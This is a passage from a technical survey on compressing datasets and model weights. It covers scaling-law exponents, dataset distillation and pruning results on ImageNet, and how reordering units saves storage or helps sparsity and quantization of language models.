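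*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a reason why more raw text helps. Suppose the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous t tokens, approaches its limit with a gap that shrinks like t^(−γ), and detecting correlations between tokens t places apart takes about t^(2β) tokens of training text. A model trained on n tokens can then use contexts of length up to about n^(1/(2β)), so the gap between its loss and the limit shrinks like n^(−γ/(2β)). The learning curves of trained models agreed with this exponent. Compressing a small collection of text cannot add long-range correlations that are detectable only in a larger one.

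### How many dimensions does an example have?

The stretched exponential depends heavily on m. Going from a million to a trillion examples doubles log n, which multiplies (log n)^m by 2^m. The compressed set becomes 8 times as large for m = 3 and 1,024 times as large for m = 10. For m = 20, it grows about a millionfold, about as much as the original dataset.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Matching only the mean of each value can require 150,529 images. Matching second moments as well can require about 11 billion, whereas ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images.

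Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that language has about ten effective dimensions, which comes from two sources. In one, *A Language and Its Dimensions* (2023), Gromov, Borodin and Yerbolova represented words, pairs of words and triples of words as vectors. In both Russian and English, the vectors filled a set of dimension close to 9. The dimension hardly grew from one word to three, but a language model's training sequence can contain thousands of tokens.

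The other is Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, who measured something different. At each position in a text, they recorded the vector of log-probabilities that a trained model assigned to all possible next tokens, then counted how many pairs of these vectors lay within a distance ε of each other. For articles from a philosophy encyclopedia, the count grew roughly as ε^6.5, so halving ε left about one pair in 90.

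The theorem applies with m = 10 only if ten numbers determine the loss on a whole training sequence and the loss depends smoothly on them at every stage of training. Neither measurement shows this. Two passages can lead a trained model to expect the same next word and still have very different losses under an untrained model. Both papers also describe fractal-like sets, which can have a low dimension without having smooth coordinates. A low dimension would make tight clusters more common but would not by itself reduce the number of moments to match.

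Even ten smooth coordinates might be too many, as they were for a million objects in the earlier illustration.

### Selecting examples or inventing new ones

Kernel-based selection generalizes moment matching. The method selects a small set whose total kernel similarity to any point is close to that of the full dataset. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)^k, this means matching the total weight and all moments up to order k. A Gaussian kernel depends on moments of every order, so a smaller set can usually match the full one only approximately.

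Dataset distillation creates synthetic examples instead of choosing existing ones. *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation* (Luo and Xu, 2025) describes three main approaches. Gradient matching looks for examples that produce similar gradients to the real data. Distribution matching looks for examples with similar feature statistics, sometimes measured with a kernel. Trajectory matching compares the paths that the weights take during training on the real and synthetic data.

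Under assumptions that make the effect of the starting point fade during training, Luo and Xu bound the extra test error for all three by a term of order 1/√n′, the same rate as for random sampling, plus a floor. The floor is the smallest mismatch that any n′ examples can achieve, so it may also fall as n′ grows. If one distilled set has to work with many optimizers and architectures, the required n′ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clearly different training setups.

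*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared selection and distillation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent. Hard labels give only the correct class. Soft labels are a teacher network's probabilities for all classes, recomputed for each cropped or altered version of an image. EL2N scores an image's difficulty by a network's average error on it during training. The coreset in the table uses the best range of difficulty for each size. RDED stitches together real image patches that a trained network classifies confidently, while SRe2L synthesizes images.

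| Training set | Hard labels, 10 images per class | Hard, 50 | Hard, 100 | Soft labels, 10 images per class | Soft, 50 | Soft, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 5.1 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| EL2N coreset | 10.3 | 38.1 | 47.2 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| RDED | 14.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 32.1 | 54.4 | 58.6 |
| SRe2L | 2.8 | 9.8 | 14.9 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 61.4 |
| Full dataset, same computation | 41.9 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 41.9 | 62.5 | 65.9 |

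With hard labels, the choice of images matters, but even the best set of 100 per class is nearly 19 points below the full dataset. Soft labels reduce that gap to about three points, even when the 100 images per class are chosen at random. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) also found that random images with soft labels beat every existing method in SRe2L's family. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports 64.9% with 200 random images per class.

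The success of soft labels is weak evidence that a few images can replace the dataset, because the labels contain much of the information the teacher learned from the full dataset.

Dey and colleagues also developed a distillation method, CA2D, which builds RDED-style images from examples of suitable difficulty. With hard labels and 50 images per class, it reached 41.7% accuracy, compared with 38.5% for RDED. With 100 per class, it reached 46.3%, below the EL2N coreset's 47.8%. Other work makes distillation faster. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) reports distilling ImageNet in 80 minutes.

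### Has anyone improved the exponent?

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for a better scaling law on real data. The paper analyses a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, that learns from a teacher using only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If the fraction of examples kept is fixed, the error eventually falls like 1/n′, as it does with random examples. If the fraction shrinks at the right rate as the dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially in n′. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN and ImageNet also improved faster than a power law over the range tested.

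This method deliberately changes the mixture of examples instead of trying to preserve the loss, as moment matching does. Training on a small set can therefore work better than training on the full one. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which this happens when an imperfect judge selects the examples, and confirms its predictions on ImageNet.

Choosing examples of the wrong difficulty can hurt accuracy, though. Sorscher and colleagues found that easy examples are better when data are scarce. In Dey and colleagues' tests with hard labels, training on the hardest 100 images per class gave 12.8% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for random images. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by such scores cannot beat the power law when 30% of the data or less remains, where a better exponent would matter most.

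The 2025 and 2026 results on ImageNet and web text do not establish a better exponent. With enough computation, discarding data can even harm language models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best after many passes through the unfiltered text. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped sufficiently large models.

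Mohri and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a large web collection could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ training operations. This doesn't contradict the compression theorem, because the filters keep or remove each document independently and don't reweight the rest to make up for what they remove. But it does show that text that looks worthless can be useful to a large model.

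Improving the data can also lower the loss without changing the exponent β. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) models the part of the loss due to limited data as B/(n^β Q^γ), where Q is a quality score between 0 and 1. In this formula, cleaner data reduce that part by a constant factor.

When text is scarce, extra computation can reduce how much of it is needed. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of real text and machine-written rephrasings of it. Simple rephrasing reduced the real text needed for a given loss by an estimated factor of 1.48. Unlike compression, rephrasing reduces the amount of real text that must be collected, although it makes the training set larger.

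## How much storage does the freedom to reorder save?

Pruning and merging save space by keeping fewer objects. A file that keeps all of them also stores their order, which has no effect on the result. A layer of n distinct units has n! equivalent orderings, so specifying one takes log₂(n!) bits. An ideal compression method could save exactly that much.

### What an order costs

Specifying the order of 4,096 units takes log₂(4,096!) bits, which is about 43,250 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes. If each unit has 8,192 weights of 16 bits, the whole layer takes about 537 million bits, and the order accounts for 0.008% of them.

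The saving is small even though the layer has so many equivalent copies, because the space needed to specify one possibility depends on how many digits the number of possibilities has. The number of orderings has 13,020 digits, while the number of possible weight settings has about 162 million. Treating reordered copies as one setting divides the number of settings by the number of orderings, which removes only 13,020 of its digits.

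The cost per object follows from the approximation

log₂(n!) ≈ n(log₂ n − 1.44).

With 4,096 units, this is 10.6 bits per unit, less than a single 16-bit weight. Doubling the width adds only one more bit per unit. The order therefore takes up a sizable share of a file only if the objects themselves are short:

| Objects | Number | Bits per object | Bits per object for the order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
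| Hidden units, 8,192 weights of 16 bits | 4,096 | 131,072 | 10.6 | 0.008% |
| The same units, weights of 4 bits | 4,096 | 32,768 | 10.6 | 0.03% |
| The same units, weights of 1 bit | 4,096 | 8,192 | 10.6 | 0.13% |
| Hidden units, 4 weights of 16 bits | 10,000 | 64 | 11.8 | 18.5% |
| Uncompressed images of 224 × 224 pixels | 1,280,000 | 1,204,224 | 18.8 | 0.002% |

Basu and Varshney (2018), in *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the freedom to reorder units saves log₂(n!) bits for a random layer with n inputs and n units, in which each connection is either present or absent. The number of bits saved grows with n, but it shrinks as a fraction of the layer's total. If present and absent are equally likely, the layer takes n² bits without this saving, and the saving is about 5% of that for n = 100 and 0.26% for n = 4,096.

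Order accounts for far more of the storage when objects are short and often repeat. A record of a million coin tosses takes a million bits, but if the order is irrelevant, the number of heads is enough, which takes only 20 bits. In *Benefiting from Disorder*, Varshney and Goyal (2007) showed that the number of bits needed to store n unordered letters from a finite alphabet grows only as log n. Ignoring order also saves storage in search indexes for large collections of vectors, which contain long lists of ID numbers whose order is irrelevant. In *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Severo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) compressed such IDs by a factor of up to seven, which made indexes of about a billion vectors 30% smaller.

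### Two ways to recover the bits

One way to save storage is to sort the units into a standard order and use a code that has entries only for sorted lists. Suppose the first weights of four units are 11, 3, 14 and 6, all whole numbers from 0 to 15. Sorted, they are 3, 6, 11 and 14. Sorting alone saves nothing, since four 4-bit numbers still take 16 bits. But of the 43,680 ways to list four different numbers from 0 to 15, only 1,820 are sorted, so 11 bits are enough to identify a sorted list.

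Basu and Varshney's algorithm records how many units have each value of the first weight, then how many units in each of these groups have each value of the second weight, and so on. It does not store the order of the units. If the weights are random and take only finitely many values, the average file is at most 2 bits longer than the theoretical minimum.

The other way, called bits-back coding, is to hide other data in the choice of order. The four units have 24 orderings, enough to represent any 4-bit message. To hide the message 1001 (9 in binary), the sender numbers the orderings from 0 to 23 in dictionary order and writes the units in ordering number 9, which is 6, 11, 14, 3. The receiver works out the ordering's number from the weights and recovers 1001. The weights take as much space as before, but the sender no longer has to store those four bits separately.

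*Entropy Coding of Unordered Data Structures* (Kunze, Severo et al., 2024) applies this idea to a sequence of objects. The encoder removes bits from the end of the compressed file, uses them to choose an ordering for the next object, and then appends the reordered object. The decoder reverses these steps. The first object saves no space because there are no earlier bits to encode in its order.

Kunze and colleagues tested the method on graphs, which consist of points and the connections between them. For small molecules, it reduced the space per bond from 2.11 to 1.14 bits. The saving is smaller when some parts are identical. The three atoms of a water molecule have six orderings, but swapping the two hydrogen atoms changes nothing, so only three orderings are distinct and ignoring the order saves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits instead of log₂ 6 = 2.58. Finding a standard order can be slow for graphs,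 since no polynomial-time method is known for all of them, but sorting is enough for the units of a layer with labelled inputs.

### Why rotations are worth more

He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, saved 3–5% of the storage for language models by using bits-back coding with rotations instead of permutations. Specifying a rotation of d coordinates takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, one angle for each pair of coordinates. For d = 4,096, that is about 8.4 million numbers, or 134 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying an ordering of the same coordinates takes about 3,100 times fewer bits.

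The storage saved by a rotation grows like d², as fast as the number of weights in a d × d matrix, so its share of the file does not shrink as the model gets wider. Rescaling ReLU units is also a continuous symmetry, but it saves only one number per unit, or 16 bits, which is not much more than the 10.6 bits saved by reordering.

The rotations that He and colleagues use are largely a by-product of first compressing the models with SliceGPT, which rotates the residual stream before each layer and deletes its least important directions. In an ordinary transformer, the residual connections force the whole stream to share one rotation. To allow different rotations, SliceGPT inserts a matrix into every residual connection, which gives each block two independent rotations. By He and colleagues' formulas, the bits recovered from these rotations equal about half the storage that the inserted matrices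 take up.

The same formulas predict a saving of about 10%. The measured saving is smaller because the method saves nothing in the embedding and output layers, which make up a large part of each model. For Llama-2-7B, SliceGPT reduced the size by 9.4%, and bits-back coding increased the reduction to 14.1%. Perplexity rose slightly, from 6.86 to 6.98, because rounding errors prevent the decoder from recovering each rotation exactly.

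### Choosing an order that helps pruning

The freedom to reorder is more useful as an aid to other compression methods. Many of these methods group neighbouring weights, and reordering changes which weights are neighbours.

One example is N:M sparsity, which keeps N of every M consecutive weights in a row and sets the rest to zero. Some graphics processors can skip the zeros in the 2:4 pattern, which makes the computation faster. The pattern does damage when more than two important weights fall into the same group of four. The table shows a matrix with two rows and eight columns before and after columns 3 and 4 trade places with columns 5 and 6:

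| | First group | Second group | Weights kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, original order | 9 8 7 6 | 1 2 1 2 | 9, 8, 2, 2 | 21 |
| Row 2, original order | 5 1 6 2 | 1 7 2 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 26 |
| Row 1, new order | 9 8 1 2 | 7 6 1 2 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 30 |
| Row 2, new order | 5 1 1 7 | 6 2 2 8 | 5, 7, 6, 8 | 26 |

The new order keeps the four largest weights in each row. Since each column belongs to one input, all rows must use the same order, and an order that keeps the largest weights in one row can lose some of them in another. If columns 1, 3, 6 and 8 form the first group, the weights kept in row 1 still sum to 30, but those kept in row 2 sum to only 19 because its four largest weights are now in the same group.

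Only the grouping matters, so the 40,320 orderings of eight columns give 35 different groupings. For 4,096 columns, the number of groupings has nearly 9,000 digits, so programs have to search for a good one without trying them all.

Older methods look for the order that keeps the highest total importance score. *PermLLM* (2025) instead learns an order that makes the pruned model's outputs as similar as possible to the original's. During training, it replaces the permutation with a table of fractions that gradient descent can adjust, with each row and column adding up to about 1. It then solves an assignment problem to turn the fractions into a permutation. To limit the computation, it reorders columns only within blocks of 64.

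The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after 2:4 pruning. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

| Method | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 4.89 | 6.24 | 7.74 |
| Wanda, original order | 9.05 | 23.42 | 24.44 |
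| Wanda, order with the highest total score | 8.51 | 21.09 | 18.76 |
| Wanda, learned order | 8.20 | 14.03 | 13.58 |
| SparseGPT, original order | 9.03 | 16.62 | 14.34 |

For LLaMA-3.1, learning the order removes more than half of the increase in perplexity that Wanda causes. The benefit is smaller on other tests. The model's average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 38.9% to 43.3%, the same as with SparseGPT, while the unpruned model scored 59.3%. Learning the order took about 2.5 hours on four processors for a model with 7 billion weights.

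Reordering can also make a pruned model worse if the importance score is poor. *CRePE* (2026) reports that when the score was the size of the weight, reordering raised the perplexity of a pruned LLaMA-2-7B from 38 to 253. The new order presumably kept more large weights, but large weights are not always the most important. With the paper's own score, reordering lowered perplexity from 10.74 to 9.80. Removing half the weights without any pattern gave 6.74, so the better order removed about a quarter of the perplexity that the 2:4 pattern had added.

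### When reordering is free

Reordering the columns of one matrix adds no work at run time if the previous layer can produce its outputs in the new order. This is always possible inside a feed-forward layer, but the residual stream must use the same order throughout the model. *ScaleBITS* (2026) found that the most sensitive channels (coordinates of the stream) are largely the same across layers, which suggests that one shared order can suit many layers.

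A program can also reorder the inputs while the model runs. *PermLLM* reports that this took 0.039 milliseconds with specially written code, while multiplying by one of the pruned matrices took 0.9 to 1.5 milliseconds.

Some methods must restore the original order when they decompress the weights, so they have to store the permutation. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) includes the permutation in its reported file sizes. For the layer of 4,096 units, even a plain list of 12-bit positions would take only 49,152 bits, so a reordering that improves compression by as little as 0.01% would save enough space to offset the list.

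### Choosing an order that helps quantization

Quantization stores each number in a few bits by rounding it to a multiple of some step size. A group of neighbouring numbers usually shares one step size, which must be large enough for the largest number in the group. Suppose the groups are (70, 3) and (60, 2), and each number can be at most seven steps from zero. The step sizes are 10 and about 8.6, so 3 and 2 both round to zero. Reordering the numbers into the groups (70, 60) and (3, 2) changes the step sizes to 10 and about 0.43. Then only 2 changes, to 2.14, and the total squared error falls from 13 to about 0.02.

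*Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune* (2020) presented an early method for reordering weights to make them easier to quantize. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PermuQuant*, sort channels by average squared size and prove that this minimizes an upper bound on the expected error. A layer's weights and inputs must use the same order, but the best order for each may differ, so Cheng and colleagues keep the new order only where it reduces the error on sample data. They tested the method on image generators. For language models, Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, describes a similar method called Atom, which moves the 128 channels with the largest values to the end and stores them in 8 bits instead of 4. The reordering adds less than 0.5% to the running time.

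The opposite order can be best if the model rotates the numbers before rounding them. A rotation spreads a large value over several coordinates. To save time, many programs rotate only small blocks. The simplest method turns a pair (x, y) into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The pair (70, 60) then becomes (91.9, 7.1), which makes the largest value larger. With the pairs (70, 3) and (60, 2), no value exceeds 51.6 after rotation. If all four numbers share one step size, the large values should therefore be in different blocks.

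In *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*, Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026) order the channels by going through them from largest to smallest and putting each into the block with the smallest total so far. They can merge the permutation, but not the rotation, into the weights. The activation function does not commute with rotations, so the model has to compute the rotation every time it runs.

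With 4-bit weights and activations and blocks of 16, the new order reduced the perplexity of Llama3 8B from 32.0 to 9.5. Rotating the whole vector at once gave 7.9, and the original model scored 6.5. With blocks of 256, reordering lowered perplexity from 8.4 to 7.9, which matches the full rotation. The advantage largely disappears in MXFP4 because this number format has a separate scale for each small group of values, so a large value affects only its own group.

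The order in which a program processes the weights can matter even if their stored order stays the same. GPTQ, a widely used rounding method, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors. Jokar explains that GPTQ's code can round the most important columns first, while most of the other weights are still free to change. *ROSE* (2026) reorders the weights for SparseGPT, and this reordering lowered the perplexity of LLaMA3-8B by 0.5 with the 2:4 pattern.

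Developers can also skip reordering. According to Jokar, the leading mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 do not permute or rotate those weights. They instead rely on separate scales for small groups of weights, higher precision for sensitive parts, and adjustments during training.
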